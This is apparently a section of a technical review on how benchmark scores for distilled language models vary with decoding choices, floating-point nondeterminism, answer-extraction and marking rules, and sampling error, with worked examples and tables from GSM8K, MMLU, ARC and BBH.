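The choice between greedy decoding and sampling seems to depend on answer length, though four papers are too few to establish a trend. The two papers that rely on greedy decoding use mostly older tests and cap answers at about 1,000 tokens or less. The other two use sampling and let models write for thousands of tokens, where loops are a greater risk. Shin and colleagues also used greedy decoding for their separate tests of visual perception, where the answer is a single letter.

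Repeated sampling also shows how reliably a model solves a problem, which one greedy answer can't. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested were right in 53.5 percent of attempts, but they solved 72.2 percent of the problems at least once in eight tries. A gap this large means the models can solve many problems that they don't solve reliably. Two student models with the same greedy score could differ widely in the size of this gap.

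Greedy decoding takes less computation than sampling, though its scores also vary somewhat from run to run. For the small students in most distillation papers, the extra computation for sampling is modest, since five samples per problem on GSM8K come to 6,595 short answers. If a paper already averages five samples, adding a greedy run increases the number of answers by only a fifth. In the LEGO-OPD experiment, the greedy run revealed a 10-point difference in how much distillation seemed to help.

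## Why greedy decoding does not give the same score every time

Two runs of the same model on the same questions often produce different text, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. This happens because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on details of the hardware and software. On a large benchmark, these differences change many individual answers but usually move the total score by about a point or less.

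### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Language models mostly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 in BF16 is 1.0078125, and anything in between has to round to one or the other. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

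- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078125
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps near 1 that are 8 times smaller, but it covers a narrower range of numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits, and its steps near 1 are 8,192 times smaller than those of FP16. In FP32, both orders give the same result for this sum, but some other sums still depend on the order of addition.

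A language model adds up thousands of products to get each of its internal values, and the order depends on how the software divides the work. Evaluation software usually runs prompts through the GPU in batches. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and then combine them. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two also changes the parts, and libraries pick different routines for different types of GPU.

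### From the last digit to a different answer

These tiny differences matter only where the two most probable tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent under one setting. Under another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Every later token depends on that word, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

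Near-ties are rare at any one token but common over a whole answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on GSM8K problems one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 197 of about 30,000 positions, or 0.65 percent. The average answer had 119 tokens, so if the changes were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

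1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 54%

The measured share was 53.8 percent. By the same arithmetic, a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens will almost never produce the same text under two settings.

### Twelve settings and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested two ordinary chat models and two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding under twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They repeated these runs in each of the three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve settings, in percentage points.

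| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

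In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems under every setting. In BF16, it solved between 11 and 16 on the A100s alone. The generated texts varied far more than the scores. For 99.6 percent of MATH500 problems, the model's text differed between at least two of the twelve BF16 runs, compared with 5.8 percent in FP32 (the paper's main text gives 2.2).

FP32 makes a greedy score repeatable, but the score may still be unrepresentative. When the researchers sampled from this model at temperature 0.7, it solved about 54 percent of the AIME problems on average, 11 points more than its FP32 greedy score.

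### What carries over to the six benchmarks

The 9-point figure does not carry over. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one moves the score by 3.3 points. If settings affect each question independently, the standard deviation of the score is

SD = √( Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) ) / N

where qᵢ is the share of settings under which the model gets question i right and N is the number of questions. The result is largest when every question is a coin toss, and for 30 questions that maximum is 9.13 points. The measured value is slightly above it, so these twelve runs probably overstate the usual variation even on AIME.

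MATH500, with 500 questions, is a better guide. If answers on the six benchmarks were as unstable as those on MATH500, a standard deviation of 1.04 points on MATH500 would correspond to about 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.6 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MMLU. The real figures may be lower, because answers on the six benchmarks are usually much shorter. Scores on single subtasks vary more. MMLU's college mathematics test has 100 questions, so one answer changing between right and wrong moves the score by a full point. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) repeated identical temperature-0 runs on that test, three other MMLU subjects and four BBH tasks.

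*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence for GSM8K. It compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU, and between 49 and 100 percent of outputs differed, depending on the model and test. Qwen2.5-3B, given a bare prompt, solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16. Nine problems were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 of the 100 results changed although the total moved by only one. Only 2 percent of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B, which had its usual chat template and scored 66 percent.

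In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested prefix caching, a common way to save time by reusing the computation for text that several prompts share, such as the instruction that zero-shot benchmark prompts often have in common. Turning the cache on changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of GSM8K answers in three models. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong, but about as many or more went from wrong to right, and average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

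Across these experiments, 2 to 19 percent of the marks changed. If changes are equally likely in either direction, two runs on all 1,319 GSM8K problems would typically differ by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Rounding could therefore explain a student's one-point lead on GSM8K, but not a ten-point lead.

### When the software changes more than the rounding

Switching the inference engine, the program that runs the model, can have a much larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference program, always in FP16, with greedy decoding and one prompt at a time. The three Qwen3 models' GSM8K scores varied by less than 0.4 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 78 percent on four of the six programs, 73.5 on LMDeploy and 61.9 on Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B also scored about 10 points lower on Ollama.

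Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between engines partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that alter token scores before the engine picks a token. When one engine scores 10 or more points lower and most of the others agree closely, the cause looks more like a default setting than rounding, and users can correct that setting if they know about it.

### Batch size as the main cause

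In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that the computations in a language model normally include no step whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. He rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions, and quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of it.

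On a public server, the number of prompts in a batch depends on how many other people are using it at that moment, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two different answers, even though the server would repeat each answer exactly if it received the same set of requests again.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large Qwen3 model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 had "New York City".

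The researchers fixed this with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each prompt in the same order whatever the batch size. They changed the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after the researchers improved the attention kernel.

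Researchers can easily miss the problem because rerunning the same script on the same machine usually produces the same batches, and so nearly all the same answers. In Verma's tests, reruns with the same attention software changed less than 1 percent of the texts, while switching to different attention software changed 39 to 55 percent.

### How the two explanations fit together

A token changes only if the order of addition changes and the resulting difference is large enough to swap the top two tokens. Batch-invariant kernels prevent the change in order, and higher precision makes a swap less likely. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the hardware, not the order in which cores happened to finish, so their measurements are compatible with He's analysis. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise calls the explanation from rounding and parallel computation true but incomplete.

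Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on another type of GPU. FP32 makes changes in results less likely across GPU types but doesn't rule them out, and it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast, a variant by Yuan and colleagues, stores the model in BF16 and converts each layer to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

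*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on three types of GPU. In BF16, between 67 and 89 percent of GSM8K answers differed on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model. On a single GPU, 6 to 19 percent differed because the batches had different contents. With LayerCast, at most 0.23 percent differed between GPU types. The researchers' own method, ReproFuse, combines FP32 with a fixed order of addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of the computation. One answer still differed, in one of the three models, and the researchers traced it to an attention kernel whose order of addition they had not fixed. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

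Their measurements show why higher precision alone can't guarantee identical text. The number of near-ties that a rounding error can flip shrinks in proportion to the size of the error, so errors ten times smaller still cause about a tenth as many changes.

### Partial repairs and training against near-ties

To reduce differences between BF16 and FP16 with less computation, Du and colleagues recomputed the model's final layer in FP32 only when the top two tokens were almost exactly tied, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the share of identical GSM8K answers rose from 41 to 63 percent, and generation took less than 4 percent longer. Recomputing at every step took about 2.5 times as long and did slightly worse, at 60 percent. The selective method did not help with batches of eight or more, which limits its use for benchmarks, where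 large batches save time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to have fewer near-ties. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the training text, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's scores for its top two tokens before it converts them to probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the gap between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ is smaller than m, which they set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding effect.

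Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the number of changed tokens on GSM8K by 35 percent and the share of answers that depended on batch size from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. But accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent, and losing almost 3 points to reduce a variation of about 1 point is not worthwhile for a benchmark. The method also didn't help on programming problems, and the remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before.

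In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty reduced token changes by 22 percent, because it made the model more confident on that kind of text. A distilled student may therefore give steadier answers than the undistilled baseline, so reproducing the student's score in a rerun doesn't show that the baseline's score is equally stable.

A rerun can also reproduce a score by luck. For one Qwen model, batch size had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two tokens at about 54 percent of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none.

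### What a paper has to record

Verma lists the details that someone would need to reproduce a greedy run exactly. For a benchmark score, the main ones are:

- the exact version of the model and its tokenizer;
- the complete text of every prompt after the software has applied the chat template;
- the inference engine, its version and its attention software;
- the number format of the weights and of the computation;
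- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model was divided among them;
- the batch size, the order of the prompts and whether prefix caching was on;
- the token limit, the stopping rule and any setting that alters token scores.

The complete prompt is on the list because a chat template can change it from one day to the next. Cooper and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date. When their runs continued past midnight, the model received different prompts on the two days. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of the outputs differed between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. They fixed the date for all their reported results.

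Even a complete record of the setup doesn't guarantee identical text, and few papers come close to providing one. According to Verma's summary of the survey by Pape and colleagues, only about 36 percent of papers that ran models locally and released no code named the engine. The Proxy-KD paper describes its protocol in one sentence, with no hardware or batch details.

Most readers need a score they can reproduce within a stated margin, not identical text. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for a single greedy run, or several sampled runs with error bars. A check that takes less compute is to repeat the greedy run with a different batch size and report both scores for both the distilled and undistilled students.

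Outside researchers can't apply these controls to a closed teacher such as GPT-4, because they can't see or set the hardware, number format or batches on OpenAI's servers. They can still save and publish the teacher's answers, so others can check the scoring without generating the same text again.

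## How an output is turned into a right or wrong mark

A model's published answers can receive different scores depending on the marking rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the same 1,000 GSM8K answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored 23.2 percent under one standard rule and 56.6 percent under another. The stricter rule required four hash signs followed directly by a number, but the model often put a dollar sign in between. That rule rejected 617 answers, of which 336 were correct.

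Biderman and colleagues regard judging whether an output is correct as the central difficulty in evaluating language models. The same answer can take many forms, and the best tools for recognizing that two texts mean the same thing are language models. Researchers also mark multiple-choice questions in several ways, even though these have only a few possible answers.

### Probabilities or written answers

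Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the full texts of the options. The zero-shot greedy protocol instead requires software to let the model write an answer and then search the text for a choice.

For an option text a with m tokens, following a prompt x, the log-likelihood is

log P(a | x) = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | x, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to m

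Each token adds zero or a negative number to an option's log-likelihood, so long options tend to score lower. To correct for this, researchers divide the total by the option's length in tokens or bytes. Another method subtracts the option's log-likelihood without the question, to measure how much the question raises the option's probability.

Suppose a prompt asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. It lists four options, including "Metal is colder" (A) and the correct "Metal carries heat away from the hand faster" (B), and ends with "Answer:". The most probable next token is "The", at 55 percent, and greedy decoding produces "The metal spoon draws heat out of your hand more quickly."

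| Marking rule | What the software finds | Choice | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | B 20%, A 12%, C 5%, D 3% | B | Right |
| Full texts, no length correction | A −6.0, B −8.8, others lower | A | Wrong |
| Full texts, divided by tokens | A −6.0 / 4 = −1.5, B −8.8 / 8 = −1.1, others lower | B | Right |
| Written answer, search for a letter | No letter | None | Wrong |
| Written answer, read by a person | The meaning of B | B | Right |

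Comparing the letters here ignores 60 percent of the probability, because the model was going to write something other than a letter. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers together had about 5 in a trillion. The software rescaled those five probabilities and returned a forecast anyway. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right.

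Guo and colleagues recommend recording the total probability of the permitted answers, which needs no answer key. If the total is low, the score describes something the model wouldn't have written, though it may still be useful. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, comparing option probabilities and reading the greedy answer can give very similar results. For 240 reading passages, each Qwen3 model's most probable option matched its greedy answer whenever the software could find one. The two methods are more likely to disagree for an undistilled base model that hasn't learned to reply with a letter.

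Biderman and colleagues note that log-likelihood scoring can rank weak models that can't yet write usable answers. But it is often impossible with a closed teacher, because many companies provide little or no access to token probabilities. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* also raises the concern that, under this scoring, the answer options can influence a model's choice more than its understanding of the question does.

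### ARC with the options hidden or shown

For years many developers tested ARC by comparing the probabilities of the option texts without listing the options in the prompt. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) points out that some questions make little sense this way, such as which item most likely has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is a good answer if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. GPT-4o classified 31 percent of ARC-Challenge questions as needing the other options.

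Showing all the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 64 to 93 percent. Borchmann also tested older models both ways to infer which method their developers had used:

| Model | Published score | Options hidden | Options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 56.0 | 55.6 | 70.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 |

Meta's published scores rose by 35.5 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3. When both models are shown the answer options, the difference is 11.7 points, so about two thirds of that rise came from a change in the test. Showing the options also changes the ranking of models, as Qwen 14B is 8 points behind Llama 65B when the options are hidden and 16 points ahead when they are shown.

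Showing the options does not help every model. In zero-shot tests by Biderman and colleagues, it raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1 to 72.4 percent, left Llama-2-7B's at about 43 percent, and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2 to 25.9 percent, which is close to chance. This fits the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models learn to choose among listed options through practice. A distilled student has usually had that practice, so its lead over the undistilled student may be much larger when the options are shown.

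### Three MMLU programs in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, compared three programs that gave the models the same questions, with five solved examples and nearly the same prompts:

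- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, required the model to produce the correct letter as its next token.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter and the option text.

If a model's most probable next token was "Zygote", for example, the original code could still mark it correct for ranking the right letter above the other three, while HELM would mark it wrong.

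| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B came first under the harness and third under the other two programs, and Falcon-7B overtook LLaMA-7B. Differences between models were also smaller under the harness, where LLaMA-65B led GPT-NeoX-20B by 15.5 points, compared with 38 under HELM.

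Scores from HELM and the original code differed by at most 2.4 points on the eight models Hugging Face tested, probably because the five examples in the prompt led the models to reply with a letter. The difference might have been larger with a zero-shot prompt.

Volunteers soon rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), the harness's default MMLU test still compares the probabilities of the four letters and does not use generated text. An MMLU score from the default harness is therefore not a greedy score, even in a paper that uses greedy decoding elsewhere. A student model also can't raise this score by learning to write answers that are easier to extract, though practice with multiple-choice questions can still help. The default BBH test, by contrast, has the model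 write an answer and then extracts it.

### Finding the choice in a written answer

To evaluate Orca 2, Mitra and colleagues compiled a long list of phrases that often come before an answer, including "Final answer", "So, the answer is" and "Final option:". Their program looked for these phrases and searched the text that followed for an option's label or exact wording, using regular expressions (search patterns for text). They applied the same patterns to every model and computed each one's parse rate, the share of answers the program could extract, which they call "format-OK". They acknowledge that better patterns could raise every model's score.

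Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The scoring program can read 98 percent of one model's answers and 85 percent of the other's, and it marks the rest wrong. If the unreadable answers are right as often as the readable ones, the first model scores 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 percent and the second 0.85 × 60 = 51.0 percent, a gap of 7.8 points between equally good models. If the program instead picked a random option for each unreadable answer, the gap would shrink to about 4.6 points.

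Dividing each score by the parse rate gives 60 percent for both models, which is correct here but not in general. If the second model had run out of tokens in all its unreadable answers and solved none of those questions, its 600 correct answers would all be among the 850 readable ones. Its score would already be 60 percent, and dividing by the parse rate would wrongly raise it to 70.6 percent.

If the program never misreads an answer, a model with score s and parse rate f solved between s and s + (1 − f) of the questions. In the example, that is 58.8 to 60.8 percent for one model and 51.0 to 66.0 percent for the other, so either model could have solved more questions.

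In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern for extracting answers found one in over 95 percent of most models' outputs on MMLU-Pro, but in only about 70 to 80 percent for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. When the main pattern failed, the researchers tried further patterns, and if those failed too, they picked an answer at random.

A program with a high parse rate can still extract the wrong text. *Refiner* (2024) gives an ARC example in which a model chose B, 41°F, when the correct answer was C, and then explained why the other options were unlikely. A program that searched the whole response for the correct option marked it right because the explanation included the words "Answer choice (C) 78°F". The mark can also depend on which match the program uses. OpenAI's simple-evals software takes the first "Answer: X" in a response, while other programs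 take the last match in case the model corrects itself.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five extraction rules on MMLU with five reasoning models. Qwen3-8B scored highest under two of the rules, ahead of the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, while Qwen3-14B scored highest under two others. The order of the two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also changed with the rule.

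*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compares several marking methods with human readings of greedy answers from eight models. It reports that demanding a fixed format in the prompt makes the answer easier to extract but can also restrict the model's reasoning. Answers that are easier to mark may therefore understate what the model can do.

### Numbers in GSM8K

The LM Evaluation Harness includes both kinds of GSM8K rule described earlier. Its strict rule takes the number after four hash signs, and its flexible rule takes the last number in the text.

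Models that write the correct answer without the hash signs lose points under the strict rule. In *zip2zip++* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini scored 37 percent with the strict rule and 75 percent with the flexible one. But the flexible rule misread 275 of 1,319 answers from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same paper, which lowered that model's score from 66 percent to 49 percent.

The choice of rule can change which of two models scores higher. *vSkipper* (2026) compared a base model with a version adapted to skip some of its layers. The adapted version scored 5.5 points worse under the flexible rule and 5.3 points better under the strict rule. Both figures were misleading. The adapted model added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the flexible rule extracted 95 as the answer. The strict rule failed on a fifth of the base model's answers because they lacked the hash signs or had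 something else after them, such as a dollar sign. A distillation experiment could have the same problem, since its two models have also learned to end their answers differently.

Both papers solved this by combining the rules, taking the number after the hash signs if there is one and otherwise the last number in the text. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 70 percent. The combined rule is a better default than either rule alone, though the last number can still be an intermediate result. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a related version of the test, the strict rule failed to find an answer in 227 to 266 outputs per setting, while the flexible rule failed in at most one. The paper cautions, however, that the flexible rule can replace a correct answer found by the strict rule with a wrong one.

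For reasoning models the effect can be very large. The table shows some of Jo and colleagues' GSM8K scores, from answers sampled at temperature 0.6. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Marking method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible rule | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Prompt requests a fixed format | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
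| Model restates its answer | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

R1-Llama-8B leads Qwen3-32B by 36 points under the flexible rule but trails it by 39 when the prompt requests a fixed format. A score of 3.3 percent for Qwen3-32B is implausible enough that researchers would look for a mistake, but a 5-point error like the one in *vSkipper* is much easier to miss.

Developers sometimes choose a scoring rule after seeing how it affects particular models' scores. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists, in order, the patterns its program tries on GSM8K, and says it uses a looser match because Gemma 3, a competing family of models, did badly under strict scoring. The looser match was fairer to Gemma 3, but a match that only requires one text to contain the other could accept 139 when the answer is 39.

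### Letters, words and brackets in BBH

BBH requires several kinds of marking. Most of its tasks have lettered options. Others are answered with True or False, yes or no, or "valid" or "invalid". In the four free-form tasks, the answer is a count, the result of an arithmetic expression (often negative), a list of words in alphabetical order, or the brackets that complete a sequence.

An extraction rule that works for one type of answer can fail on another. Searching for capital letters doesn't help with a sorted word list, and a program that drops minus signs will mark correct negative answers wrong. If a model separates its sorted words with commas and the answer key uses spaces, an exact match fails even when every word is in the right place. A task with 250 questions makes up 3.8 percent of BBH's 6,511 questions, so failing to extract the answers for one such task could lower a model's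 score by almost 4 points.

Mitra and colleagues reduced the number of answer types by treating classification tasks as multiple choice, with the possible classes as the options. A paper that includes the free-form tasks needs a rule for each of them and should report a parse rate for each task, because the program could fail on every answer in one task and still parse 96 percent of answers overall.

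### Language models as markers

Many researchers now use a language model to find the answer in a response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first applied a series of search patterns to multiple-choice responses, including those for MMLU and ARC. It then used GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer letter, and kept the pattern's result only if GPT-4o-mini returned no letter.

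Jo and colleagues instead had the tested model restate its own answer. Their software gave the model the question and its earlier reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and on MMLU compared the probabilities of the answer letters. This raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model. It also ranked the Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues see as a sign that the method is more accurate. That argument is weak because it assumes that larger models score higher, which the test should establish. They have better evidence from reading 300 MMLU responses on which the two methods disagreed, where the restated answer matched their own reading far more often than the extracted one. However, the method changes the test, because a model that ran out of tokens while reasoning gets another chance to answer.

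A language model that judges correctness can be badly biased. Jo and colleagues had several open models grade answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-32B's answers scored 3.1 percent when Qwen3-32B itself was the judge and 93.9 percent when R1-Llama-8B was. According to the paper, Qwen3-32B tended to reject correct answers and R1-Llama-8B to accept wrong ones. Molfese and colleagues also found systematic errors when language models only extracted the answer and did not judge it.

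These results don't contradict Hua and colleagues' finding that a judge made scores much steadier across prompts. Their judge was a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and even a biased judge can give steady scores. Researchers therefore need to check any judge against human marks. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a person marked 1,200 answers from three models on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The developers compared those marks with the ones from search patterns and language models, and relied on language models for their evaluation.

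### What the standard software leaves open

The LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and OLMES are meant to make scores comparable, but none specifies every choice in a zero-shot greedy test.

Researchers can use the LM Evaluation Harness to share complete test definitions. Each test has a version number that its maintainers raise whenever a change affects the scores. Users can still change the settings, and they have to decide which GSM8K scoring rule to report. In version 0.4.12, which *Certifying Compressed Language Models* used, turning on a chat template also moves each solved example into its own conversation turn by default. This doesn't affect zero-shot prompts, but it could change the few-shot score that a paper compares with its zero-shot score.

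HELM's maintainers run the models themselves, which removes many differences between laboratories. According to Jo and colleagues (2025), HELM converts a generated answer to lower case, removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and compares the result with the answer key. This works for answers such as "B." or "b", but not for an answer at the end of a page of reasoning.

*OLMES* (2024), a standard from the Allen Institute for AI, specifies which length correction to use for each benchmark in log-likelihood scoring. This removes a choice that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the results. For six base models with one to seven billion parameters, the recommended correction came within 0.6 points of the best one on ARC-Challenge, 0.2 on CSQA and 1.2 on MMLU. But the standard prescribes five solved examples, and its length corrections do not apply to answers that a model writes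 out.

A paper can fill these gaps in a few lines. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) names version 0.4.13.dev0 of the harness and describes its GSM8K test: all 1,319 problems, five examples, the exact prompt layout, greedy decoding, at most 1,024 new tokens and the stopping conditions. The harness takes the number after the hash signs and removes commas, dollar signs and a final period. The paper does not state whether the search pattern accepts dollar signs. Removing them helps only if it does, and the strict rule that rejected Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers did not accept them.

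Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the models' outputs along with the code. Anyone can then apply both GSM8K rules to the saved answers, or read the ones the rules mark differently, without running the model again.

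## How large a difference the benchmarks can detect

Because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, a student model's score depends slightly on which ones were chosen, and a small lead over another student may be due only to that choice. ARC, CSQA and GSM8K have about 1,200 to 1,300 questions each. On tests of that size, two students' scores have to differ by roughly 3.5 to 4 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

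### The error in one score and in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Researchers want to know how a model would do on the whole pool, and the benchmark score is an estimate of that. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

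In the Proxy-KD experiment, the Llama-2-7B student scored 53.07 percent on GSM8K, or 700 correct answers out of 1,319. The standard error is √(0.5307 × 0.4693 / 1,319), or 1.37 points. About 95 percent of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the score on the whole pool of questions, so the margin here is plus or minus 2.7 points. The error is largest for scores near 50 percent, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

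The difference between two models A and B has a larger error, because both scores are uncertain:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The same student scored 49.51 percent, or 653 correct answers, when Chen and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's text alone. The standard error of the difference is 1.95 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of 3.8 points. The gain of 3.56 points is slightly smaller than this margin, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 7 points.

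This kind of error matters only if researchers care about more than the questions in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where the goal is to know those particular answers. Researchers who distill a model want it to solve arithmetic problems beyond the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set, so the error matters for them.

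### Proxy-KD's gains over plain black-box distillation

The table applies the formula to all six benchmarks. Chen and colleagues don't report how many questions they used, so the table assumes the usual number for each benchmark and, for AGIEval, the 2,546 English questions used in *Lion*.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4's text alone | Proxy-KD | Gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 34.71 | 36.59 | +1.88 | 2.6 |
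| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 66.85 | 71.09 | +4.24 | 3.7 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 46.68 | 53.40 | +6.72 | 1.7 |
| CSQA | 1,221 | 74.43 | 75.18 | +0.75 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 49.51 | 53.07 | +3.56 | 3.8 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 49.82 | 51.35 | +1.53 | 1.2 |

The gains on ARC, BBH and MMLU are larger than their margins, but the gains on GSM8K, AGIEval and CSQA are not. The CSQA gain amounts to about nine questions. MMLU has more than ten times as many questions as GSM8K, so it can detect a gain less than half the size of the GSM8K gain.

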